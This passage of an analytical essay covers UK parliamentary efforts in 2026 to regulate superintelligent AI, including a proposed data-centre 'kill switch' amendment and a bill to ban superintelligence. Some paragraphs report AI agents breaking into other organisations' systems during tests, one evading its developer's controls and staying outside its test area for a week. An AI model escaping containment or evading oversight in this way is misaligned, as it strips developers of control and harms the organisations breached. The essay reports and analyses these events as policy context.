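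Signing an early day motion takes about as little commitment as signing ControlAI's statement, possibly less, so the difference is explained at least in part by the number of MPs who signed, not by how committed each one was. Ministers had good reason to think a climate bill would pass easily when nearly two-thirds of the House had already asked for one, but support from 7% of MPs gave them no reason to think the same of an AI bill.

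The Big Ask also had far more supporters outside Parliament. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined its coalition, many with members in every constituency. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails. By 2005, politicians of all parties had broadly accepted climate change, though no country had yet passed the kind of binding national law the campaign wanted. In 2026, many MPs still had no settled view on whether superintelligence was possible.

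lgonza and the co-author note that the Big Ask reached the Queen's Speech after 18 months and that ControlAI had 125 signatures after 16. These are different sorts of milestone, one a government's decision to legislate and the other a campaign's own membership. They do concede that signatures aren't the same as policy. A new session of Parliament opened on 13 May 2026, close to the 18-month mark for ControlAI, and by that December ministers had still not introduced a frontier AI bill in it.

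## Debates and amendments to the cyber security bill, 2026

In January 2026 peers debated superintelligence twice in three weeks. Both debates were questions for short debate, a Lords format in which members make brief speeches and a minister must reply on the record. There is no vote, so the debates couldn't change the law.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January. He told peers that the coming of superintelligence was "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In his question, he quoted the head of MI5, who had warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". This was a good choice, because ministers find it easier to dismiss a campaign group than their own security service. But the MI5 head had called these "potential future risks", which is a reason to prepare but doesn't indicate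 how soon the danger might arrive.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, went further on 29 January, when he asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Foster, the former First Minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group. The Bishop of Hereford urged ministers to back a moratorium (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI*, 2026).

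Hunt's model was the Warnock committee, which the government set up in 1982 to consider fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory, which Parliament put into law in 1990. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, said a Lords committee on AI had recommended the same approach eight years earlier but that, sadly, nobody had followed it (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

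The Warnock example is probably the best argument the supporters of a moratorium had. It shows that Parliament can forbid one line of research in a fast-moving field while the rest continues. But the 14-day limit on embryo research is easy to measure, and nobody has an equivalent measure of how close a model is to superintelligence. Britain could also enforce the embryo rule on its own, while a moratorium on superintelligence would need at least the United States and China to take part.

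Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who handled the subject in the Lords, had already used the first of those objections. When Hunt asked on 26 January about plans to regulate superintelligent AI, she replied that people still disagreed about its definition and whether it was achievable. She pointed to AISI's work on assessing risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). In the debate three days later, she began with what advanced AI could do for science, public services and economic growth. Doubts about the definition are a fair objection to a ban, but they don't explain why the government had not yet kept Labour's manifesto promise to put duties on the developers of existing models.

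On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security. He added that ministers would "legislate where necessary", carefully and without stifling innovation, but gave no date for legislation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). In May 2024, speaking for Labour in opposition, he had told the Lords that his party "would urgently introduce binding regulation".

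### A new session and an old bill

Backbenchers who wanted more than a debate needed a government bill to amend. The best available was the cyber security bill, which ministers had introduced in November 2025. It would update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, which require companies that run essential services such as energy and transport to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The bill would extend these requirements to data centres, where AI models are trained and run, although Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* points out that it would not cover all of them.

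AI came up early in the debates, on 5 February, when MPs in a Commons committee discussed amendments on reporting incidents that involved AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he appreciated the intention but that the bill didn't single out any source of risk for reporting. The Conservative shadow minister didn't support the amendments either. When someone asked whether the coming King's Speech might revisit an AI bill, which would make such amendments obsolete, the chair, Esther McVey, cut them off: "Order. That is not relevant now." TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* has the exchange.

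The speech on 13 May does not seem to have promised an AI bill. On 4 June, a peer opened another short debate by asking whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI bill, and answered "Yes". The peer also accused the government of "taking a wait-and-see, voluntary and so-called domain-specific approach", according to Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*. That complaint would have been odd if ministers had just announced a bill, and they had not introduced one on frontier AI by December.

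The cyber security bill carried over into the new session, whereas a private member's bill would have had to start again. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that the government brought the bill back on 14 May at report stage, when the whole Commons can amend it.

### How the kill switch would have worked

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled new clause 12. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with him on it. The name "kill switch" is slightly misleading, because the clause would not itself have given ministers one. It said that regulations "may" give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers", so a minister who disliked the idea could have chosen not to make the regulations.

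If ministers had written them, the text in Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have led to something like this:

1. Operators of data centres that train or run AI install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order. They keep a secure line open to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency drills. Failing to do so is a criminal offence.
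2. An emergency occurs, and the Secretary of State orders the shutdown of an AI system or of a whole data centre.
3. If the operator has broken the regulations, or seems about to, the Secretary of State or a person the minister has chosen can close the premises and turn off the systems directly.
4. Within seven days the Secretary of State gives Parliament a report with the reasons for the order, and takes reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House.
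5. The operator reports on the incident and takes measures to prevent another before starting up again.

The definition of an emergency required the Secretary of State to have reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had suffered a security or operational compromise, that an AI system running in a data centre had caused it or contributed to it, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". That term covered large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or defence, and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The definition applied whether the AI had acted by itself or a criminal gang had used it.

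This test would have ruled out most of what people complain about in AI. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people would have met the test only if it had also compromised a network.

The safeguards for operators were weaker than Sobel described. He told MPs that any operator served with a direction would have "an immediate right to apply for relief" in the High Court. The clause provided written notice and a right to apply to the court only for step 3, where officials close a building or turn systems off themselves. It provided no equivalent for the order in step 2, though a company could presumably have asked for a judicial review, as it can with most ministerial decisions. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a proposed shutdown, but the clause only required notice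 of action already "taken", given as soon as reasonably practicable. Once a case reached the High Court, a judge could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, or ordered compensation.

Switching off a whole data centre to stop one AI model could also cause the kind of disruption the power was supposed to prevent, an objection nobody raised in the Commons debate on the clause. The bill treats large data centres as essential services because hospitals, banks and government departments depend on them. The clause allowed the minister to shut down the AI system alone, which would nearly always be the better option, but someone would have to know which machines it was running on. This is an argument for the drills and a reason to doubt Sobel's claim that the costs would be "minimal", since he counted the equipment but not the consequences of using it.

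### The gap where superintelligence should be

Sobel told MPs on 2 June that the kill switch would cover two threats, AI-driven cyberattacks and "the development of superintelligent AI that is utilising UK data centres" (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, similarly said the amendment would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil.

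The clause dealt with the first threat quite well but hardly addressed the second. A company training a superintelligence in a British data centre might not have compromised any network yet. The definition also covered only AI systems that a substantial number of people in Britain, or the providers of essential services, could already use, which would exclude a secret model still in training. The minister could therefore have ordered a shutdown only after the system was in use and had started to do damage, which would probably be too late on ControlAI's own account of superintelligence.

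Sobel also said ministers could use the power where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong", but the clause required them to believe that there "is" a compromise. A government that liked the idea could have offered to fix this by changing a few words.

Superintelligence appeared only at the end, in the part about reporting. The Secretary of State would have had to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency. Each report would have had to consider hostile uses of AI, the ability of autonomous systems to carry out cyberattacks, and the development of superintelligent AI, which the clause described in the same words Miotti had used the previous December. According to ControlAI, this could have been the first definition of superintelligence in law. That claim is generous, since the words described a topic for a report and no power or offence depended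 on them. The reports could still have been useful, because ministers who had told peers that the definition was a matter of debate would have had to tell Parliament twice a year what they thought was happening.

### A model hosted abroad

Most of the leading models belong to American companies, so it's worth working through a case in which the model isn't in Britain.

Suppose a British electricity company uses an American AI model, running in a Virginia data centre, to help balance its grid. One night the model starts sending commands that shut down substations, and blackouts spread across the Midlands. This meets most of the definition of an emergency, because an essential network has been compromised, an AI system contributed to it, and the disruption is large.

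The Secretary of State would struggle to find somebody to give the order to. The amendment's supporters consistently described it as a power over data centres in Britain. Even if a court read it more widely, the Secretary of State could not send anyone to close a data centre in Virginia, and the operator there would have no secure line to London and no practice at using one. Without a new law, a minister could already phone the developer, which might cut off the electricity company's access within minutes. Shutting down a British data centre that hosts the electricity company's own control software might make the blackout worse.

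An order to the electricity company to stop using the model would help. The company is in Britain, so the order would work wherever the model is. The government's bill already provided for such orders, and in this case ministers' power would have been more useful than Sobel's.

An attack is harder to stop if criminals abroad are using the model to break into the grid and the electricity company never used it, because the company then has no model to disconnect. A British kill switch would help only if the attack was passing through a British data centre. Otherwise the government would have to rely on ordinary cyber defence and on asking the American authorities to act.

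New clause 12 would be most effective if the developer also kept copies of the model in a data centre near London to give British customers quicker answers. The minister could shut those copies down even if the developer refused to do so. But the copies in Virginia would keep running, and the developer's software might send British requests to them.

Miotti had argued that Britain was "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug". A model hosted abroad would have to be shut down there. MPs had a recent example of this dependence on other countries when they debated the clause on 16 June. In the week before, the Trump administration had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Melanie Ward, the Labour MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy, took this to mean that nobody outside the United States should have access to them. She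 used the example to show how worried even a government that disliked regulation had become. The controls also showed that the US government could decide whether British companies had access to the models.

### Who backed it

Eleven MPs added their names to Sobel's.

| Party | Co-sponsors |
|---|---|
| Labour | Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett, John Whitby |
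| Conservative | George Freeman, Sir Desmond Swayne |
| Plaid Cymru | Ben Lake |
| Independent | Iqbal Mohamed |

Freeman was a useful recruit because, as a former science and technology minister, he could not easily be accused of disliking the industry. Duncan-Jordan, Leishman and McDonnell were known rebels. Bloore, Niblett and Whitby had all entered Parliament in 2024 and had more to lose by annoying the whips, so ministers probably learned more from their support than from the rebels'.

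The front benches of the two largest opposition parties did not take up new clause 12. Victoria Collins, who led for the Liberal Democrats on 16 June, went through a long list of her party's amendments without mentioning it. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, concentrated on hostile states, particularly China. Both parties wanted a tougher bill but promoted their own proposals.

### The debate on 16 June

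Sobel's speech was mostly about cyberattacks. He reminded MPs that a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which provides services to the NHS, had disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments in 2024 and cost at least £32.7 million. He said newer AI models made such attacks more dangerous, citing Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. He raised superintelligence near the end of the speech, according to Hansard (2026).

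He cited the precedent of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make sweeping temporary regulations in an emergency. The precedent is fair, but it slightly weakens his case, because a government facing an AI catastrophe might be able to use the act to shut down a data centre. However, it would have to write the regulations during the crisis, and no operator would have practised for them.

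Ward gave the strongest speech in support. She said Parliament should have paid attention to social media more than a decade earlier, had just seen how hard it was to ban under-16s from it, and should not make the same mistake with AI. She also said Britain had no way to turn off AI systems that got out of control, and called this "clearly unacceptable". Another Labour MP, Luke Myer, whose area had lost online council services in a 2020 cyberattack, also called for last-resort powers over data centres.

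Narayan replied that the bill already contained what they needed. It would let the Secretary of State direct a regulated organisation if a compromise of its network, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. He gave an example that closely matched Sobel's concern, saying the minister could require an organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model".

This was a good answer, better than the ones ministers had given peers in January. The government's power covered threats as well as actual compromises, and it did not require the risk to be catastrophic. It was also in the bill itself, so it did not have to wait for regulations. It is the power that works in the case of the Virginia data centre.

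As Narayan described the power, the order goes to the organisation whose own network is in danger. If an AI system in a British data centre attacked a hospital while the data centre was running perfectly, the minister could tell the hospital to disconnect, but it is less clear that he could tell the data centre to stop. Sobel's clause was aimed at the source of the attack. Narayan also did not mention equipment, drills or the reports to Parliament, and a power to give orders is less useful if the recipient has never worked out how to carry them out.

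More generally, he argued that the bill was "intentionally technology and incident-agnostic". He said this about a different set of amendments, on Chinese-made components that connect devices to mobile networks, but he had given the same reason in February for rejecting special rules on AI incidents. The argument has some merit, because a law that lists specific dangers will miss new ones, and the 2018 regulations had dated badly because they listed the sectors that seemed critical at the time. But a neutral law doesn't require anybody to prepare for AI in particular. Chi Onwurah, who had tabled some of the amendments on components, accepted his argument only after he agreed to work with her committee on risks from specific technologies.

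Sobel asked for a meeting with the minister for himself and Ward. Narayan took another MP's question straight afterwards and answered that one instead.

### No vote

Sobel had already said of new clause 12 that he would "not be pushing it to a vote", and he asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. The Commons therefore never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes that day, all on other matters. A Liberal Democrat proposal for a strategy on digital sovereignty lost by 255 to 77, and a Conservative proposal for a register of hostile states lost by 258 to 151. Sir Iain Duncan Smith's attempt to stop regulators from sharing information with countries that don't hold fair trials came closest, losing by 246 to 162.

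Those results suggest that Sobel was wise not to force a vote. Two of the three defeated proposals had the support of an opposition front bench from the start, and the Conservative front bench backed Duncan Smith's. Sobel had 11 co-sponsors but no front-bench support. A vote would have shown which MPs were prepared to defy the government over AI, and the number might have been embarrassingly small. By avoiding one, he kept the minister's goodwill, but the campaign did not find out how many of the 44 MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement would vote for a specific proposal.

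Another AI proposal, amendment 6, got even less attention. It would have required the national cyber incident response team to pass AISI the technical details of any reported incident that materially involved machine learning, within 72 hours of receiving the report (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). This would have cost companies almost nothing, since they would already have submitted the report. It would also have given AISI a legal right to some information for the first time, though from another public body rather than a developer. Narayan didn't mention the amendment in his reply, and there was no vote.

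During the debate, a Northern Ireland MP asked whether the EU's AI Act would apply there under the Windsor framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps some EU law in force in Northern Ireland. If it did, part of the United Kingdom would have binding AI rules that Parliament had not passed. Narayan said the question was still under consideration and that the EU had made a proposal. Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, called the EU law "awful" and wanted no part of the country to be subject to it.

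The bill then passed its third reading without a vote. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined in September to support Sobel's next proposal, a separate bill to ban superintelligence, but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks.

### The bill in the Lords

The Lords version of the cyber security bill is dated 17 June, the day after it left the Commons. Peers debated it on 14 July, when the government described data centres as a key part of modern life that needed regulating as an essential service (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Over the summer, peers tabled amendments for Grand Committee, which meets outside the main chamber. Peers can't vote there, so a single objection is enough to stop an amendment. Its sponsor gets a reply from the minister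 and, if unsatisfied, can bring the amendment back at report stage.

Several of the amendments concerned AI or the bodies that might oversee it. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and professor of engineering, proposed giving AISI statutory powers, in amendments included in UK Parliament's list for 26 August. Peter Kyle had promised in 2024 to put AISI on a legal footing, but no bill had followed, so Tarassenko was trying to add part of the missing AI bill to this one. His proposal came closest to what campaigners for frontier regulation had been asking for. An institute with legal powers could examine a model before something went wrong, whereas a kill switch is for use afterwards.

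Lord Birt, a crossbencher who once ran the BBC, proposed a single regulator. The bill kept enforcement divided between several bodies, with Ofcom responsible for data centres and the Information Commission for some digital services. Lord Holmes, whose second AI bill had died with the previous session, tabled 48 amendments. He had argued since 2023 for one authority to look across all the regulators. Both proposals raised the question of whether one organisation could know enough about every industry it covered.

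Baroness Kidron proposed amendments on which data centres and products the bill would cover. Under the bill, whether a data centre is regulated depends on its rated IT load, roughly the amount of power its computers can draw. One of her amendments would have let Ofcom include a smaller data centre if an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life. The amendment, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would also have given AISI a part in the decision. Although electricity is a sensible measure of a data centre's size, it is a poor measure of danger, because a modest data centre can run a very capable model that someone else has trained. An amendment she proposed earlier in August dealt with whether the law covered AI products and chatbots.

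Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, proposed narrowing the bill's requirement that companies report a data centre incident that "could have had" a significant impact by deleting those words, according to UK Parliament. Operators would not have had to report every near miss, but they would still have had to report incidents likely to have a serious effect. For AI, near misses may be the most valuable reports, since regulators would want to hear about a system that almost got out of control before one does. But a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports might overlook the important one.

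By 26 August Baroness Lloyd had tabled government amendments that added a new clause on "vendor-related directions" and rewrote the bill's summary of the Secretary of State's powers to match. Judging by its title, the clause was about orders concerning particular suppliers, which had been one of the main worries of the MPs who spoke about Chinese components in June. An AI developer is also a supplier, so such a power could conceivably apply to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, but neither the title nor the new summary mentioned AI. Ministers were evidently willing to widen the bill after it left the Commons, and they did so in the technology-neutral way that Narayan had defended.

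The bill was still attracting questions in the autumn, after Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The Lords Constitution Committee, which checks bills for their effect on the constitution, wrote to Lloyd about it on 22 October, and she replied on 30 October, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

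## The bill to ban superintelligence and the letter to Andy Burnham, July to November 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. That month the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2026) published a letter congratulating him and urging him to break with the big American technology firms over their market power and tax avoidance. Campaigners for frontier regulation had a different complaint. Burnham gave them some encouragement by bringing Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, into the cabinet. He later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to do this, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

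Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Sobel's kill switch amendment had ended in June without a vote. In a July article for PoliticsHome, he argued that ministers should treat superintelligence as a national security priority. He also wanted AI safety on the agenda of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain would chair in 2027.

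### One bill, two titles

Sobel had his ten-minute speaking slot on 8 September. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion, "Artificial superintelligence", between a ministerial statement on online safety and the Health Bill. Parliament's website calls the resulting bill the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, as Stan reported, but ControlAI and the law firms that wrote about it call it the Artificial Superintelligence *Security* Bill.

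ControlAI drafted the bill and published it the day before Sobel's speech, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. It is unclear whether Parliament ever printed its own text. In September, law firms quoted the main definition with "capability" where ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has "capabilities", so ControlAI may have revised other wording too.

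In his speech Sobel said AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but that superintelligence was different because "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as Pinsent Masons reported, and told MPs that "we need to take back control". "Take back control" was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, an odd choice for a Labour MP, though it might appeal to Conservatives.

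### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

Clause 3 defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that could seriously harm national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police in their work.

Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a system is better than people at physics or poetry. This avoids some of the disagreement over what superintelligence is, which Baroness Lloyd had described to peers in January. A court would also find it easier to hear evidence about whether a system could disable police communications than about whether it was cleverer than a human.

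But the definition also depends on how good the authorities are. If a police force runs on old software, a fairly ordinary model might be able to defeat it, and the same model would no longer count as superintelligent once the force updated its software. The clause does not specify whether a system has to defeat all four authorities or only one. It also does not require the system to act alone, so lawyers could argue over a model that cannot defeat an authority by itself but would enable a criminal gang to do so.

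In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. One agent had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised, according to Fortune (2026). The models got past OpenAI's controls and Hugging Face's defences, but that falls some way short of defeating the British state. A prosecutor would have to show that the same models could do something similar to, for example, the Ministry of Defence, and that serious damage to national security would follow.

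An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions comes closer to meeting the definition. In November Burnham told MPs that it had been "enabled using AI tools". But benefit payments continued and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data, so it would be hard to call this serious damage to national security. Current models probably fall outside the definition, but the uncertainty matters to developers because the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

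If a company trained a model in 2027 that could break into almost any network and run thousands of copies of itself at once, the model would count as superintelligent even if it obeyed every instruction in testing and had never attacked anybody. The definition depends only on what a system can do. ControlAI would presumably welcome that result, since it doubts that a model that obeys in testing would keep obeying.

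Prosecutors would struggle to prove this. They couldn't test the model against the real army, so they would need simulations and expert witnesses. AISI wrote to Burnham in November that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but that this remained "highly uncertain". If an expert witness expressed the same uncertainty to a jury, the prosecution would probably fail.

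### The ban itself

Clause 7 makes it a crime to develop superintelligence, or to help someone else develop it, on purpose or recklessly. Clause 9 makes it a crime to deploy or operate it. The ban also applies to the government, so the Ministry of Defence could not build a superintelligence. A developer who acted on purpose could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence.

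Intention would be difficult to prove. When the head of an AI company says he is building superintelligence, he usually means a system that is better than people at most work, and he could honestly deny that he meant to build one that can defeat the army. Recklessness is the more useful charge. The prosecution would have to show that there was a substantial risk, and that the developer ignored it or carried on where a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped.

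Some developers' employees have made that argument easier to make. On 9 September, the day after Sobel's speech, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) A prosecutor could cite that as evidence that a company knew about the risk.

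However, the offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. An American laboratory that trains a model in Texas with American staff would be free to continue. A team in London that designs a model and then trains it on computers abroad could be committing a crime, which would worry Google DeepMind, which is based there. The easiest way to comply would be to move the team. Unless other countries passed similar laws, the ban might do more to relocate work on superintelligence than to prevent it.

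### Precursors, where the bill would bite first

Nobody has a simple measure of how close a model is to superintelligence, so the bill would control three "precursors", its term for things that lead towards superintelligence.

- **Computing power.** The Secretary of State would designate major suppliers, such as cloud companies, and they would keep records of who used their AI hardware, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, why. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, rather as banks report suspected money laundering.
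- **Dangerous skills.** There are four of these to begin with: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. A system has the skill only if it can use it with little meaningful human direction.
- **AI research done by AI.** This means setting out to let AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research without a person approving the aims, designs and methods before each important stage.

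Ministers would have to write regulations telling developers how to avoid making a model materially better at the four skills. Developers would filter their training data, avoid rewarding the model for behaviour that builds those skills, and watch for related abilities that might carry over. Before making the regulations, the Secretary of State would have to explain to Parliament which threats the precautions addressed, how each would work, and why they went no further than necessary. The Secretary of State would then review the explanation at least every six months. This requirement is one of the better parts of the draft, because it would make ministers show their reasoning in a field where the evidence changes quickly.

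A model's skills tend to improve together. A model that gets better at finding bugs in software will usually get better at hacking, even if its developer didn't intend that. Under clause 8, a material improvement in one of the four skills is enough for a court to presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. The developer would then have to argue that it had behaved reasonably.

For example, a Manchester security firm might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Clause 7 counts this as helping to develop superintelligence, even though the firm has no interest in doing so, because it is deliberately improving a model's ability to hack without much human direction. The bill specifically rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial. A judge could consider the firm's precautions only when sentencing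 it. Burnham told the Commons on 9 September that AI "could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer", and he might have had products like this firm's in mind.

The ban on AI research done by AI would also have an immediate effect. AISI told Burnham that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models". An engineer in London who designs an experiment and asks a model to write the code would be within the law, because a person has approved the design. A laboratory that lets its agents choose and run their own experiments would break the law, and the maximum penalty would be the same as for building superintelligence.

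So the bill is much broader than its title. Sobel presented it to MPs as a ban on something that doesn't exist yet, but if Parliament had passed it, it would first have caused legal problems for people improving today's models. Supporters could fairly answer that a ban which starts only once superintelligence exists would be useless. That's a good argument for controlling some precursors, but it doesn't justify controls so broad that they cover the firm in Manchester.

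### Who would enforce it, and how

| What a person or company does | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Develops, deploys or operates superintelligence | Life in prison for a person; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Sets AI to do AI research without human approval | The same |
| Fails to take the required precautions on dangerous skills | A fine that ministers would set |
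| Conceals records or gives false information | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Obstructs an inspector or ignores an official order | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Breaks the rules on computing records | A civil penalty |

A company that kept breaking the ban could also face a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with sales of £30 billion a year, the first fine could reach £3 billion and the daily one about £4 million. The daily fines would take two years to match the first, so a rich developer determined to continue might be able to afford them. Losing the model would hurt the developer more. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the model, its code and the hardware, and order their destruction unless investigators needed them.

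Anyone who took part in a company's offence, including an employee, would also be guilty unless they could show that they had not intended to take part, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. This is a heavy burden for a junior engineer who sees only a small part of a project.

The bill would put the Home Secretary, rather than the technology ministers, in charge. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to any AI system and test it. They could also stop the company from watching the test or keeping details of it, so that the company couldn't train its next model to pass. AISI cannot require any of this, a weakness that was in the news that week because the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

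The bill would give the Secretary of State two further powers to use before a disaster. The first would be to suspend a company's work if the Secretary of State thought the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that the work risked contributing to superintelligence. The second would be to issue an emergency direction lasting up to six months if one of the four dangerous skills was approaching a level that threatened national security, even if the company had done nothing wrong. New clause 12, Sobel's kill switch, could have been used only after a network had been compromised. The emergency power therefore better fits the danger Sobel described to MPs, but it also gives ministers more room to misjudge that danger, and the bill provides no special right of appeal.

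Parts of the draft needed more work. The criminal offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, but ministers would have six months to set up the schemes protecting whistleblowers and people who report accidents. For up to three months, an engineer who discovered that a model had become dangerous could risk prosecution by admitting it. Clause 18 also refers to a subsection of clause 14 that doesn't exist, and clause 20 attaches a fine to the wrong paragraph. A committee of MPs could easily fix such mistakes if the bill reached one.

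### A duty to seek a ban everywhere else

The bill's biggest weakness is that most work on superintelligence happens abroad. To address this, its last substantial part would require the Secretary of State to seek an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and control its precursors. The agreement would include inspections and measures to pressure countries that refused to join.

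Ministers would host or co-host at least two ministerial meetings a year. They would also prepare plans in case somebody builds a superintelligence anyway, rehearse them every six months, and show the full plans to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies. Each year they would report to Parliament on what they had done to get a treaty.

A duty to *seek* an agreement is the most Parliament could sensibly impose, since no British law can make another country sign. The yearly report would at least make it awkward for ministers to do nothing. But the only governments the bill requires ministers to engage with are those of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A worldwide ban would not be worth much without China, which has several leading developers, yet the bill covers China only under "such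 other states" as the Secretary of State considers appropriate.

American support also looked unlikely. Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a similar ban in Congress, but Pinsent Masons thought it had little chance against the Trump administration and the Republican majority.

### The letter of 11 September

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham. They asked him to support the bill, use Britain's year chairing the G20 to pursue an international agreement, and assemble "a coalition of the willing" against what they saw as a threat to British and global security. The Guardian first reported the letter, and ControlAI published it.

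The signatories included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians. Fifteen, about one in five, were former ministers. Better-known signatories included Lord Butler, John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin.

The first four were already on ControlAI's list of supporters in May, so the letter drew on the same people. That list included 93 members of the Commons and Lords, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, though a few hereditary peers had since lost their seats. Even if everyone who signed the letter came from the list, a noticeable minority of the statement's Westminster supporters did not sign, and any signatories from outside the list would make that minority larger.

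Still, this was an impressive result for ControlAI. In its statement it had asked only for the regulation Labour had promised, whereas in the letter it asked for a particular bill that included life sentences. In June only 11 MPs had co-sponsored the kill-switch amendment, a far milder proposal. The summer's incidents explain some of the difference, as does the fact that peers could sign the letter but couldn't co-sponsor an amendment in the Commons. Some signatories may also have supported the general idea of a ban without having read all 42 clauses.

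Seventy people are about 5% of Parliament. Burnham could refuse them without worrying about a vote.

### Darren Jones asks for a treaty and no ban

The same week, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote a letter to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, asking for "a new multi-national treaty for the regulated and safe development of superintelligence". He said this was "not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour", according to LBC.

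Both letters asked Burnham to pursue an international agreement. The treaty in Sobel's bill would stop anyone from building superintelligence, while Jones's would set the conditions for building it. Jones would presumably allow a system if the company could show it was safe, but Sobel's bill would ban even a safe superintelligence if it had the ability to defeat the authorities.

Jones's version would be more acceptable to governments that want the benefits, and much more acceptable to Washington. But it assumes that somebody can work out how to develop superintelligence safely, which Sobel told MPs nobody knew how to do. If Sobel is right, an honest regulator under Jones's treaty would have to refuse every application, and the two proposals would have the same effect until a developer claimed to have solved the problem.

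### The government says no

Figueiredo reported that the government had refused to support the bill by the day Sobel introduced it but was "exploring" narrower measures. The government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach.

Responding that week to the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, the Cabinet Office told LBC that Britain had the best-funded AI security institute in the world, and that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It said the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone", and that policy had to follow the evidence. When peers proposed their own kill switch powers for the cyber security bill, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain couldn't "simply turn AI off", because others could still develop or misuse the same systems abroad, according to Mondaq (2026).

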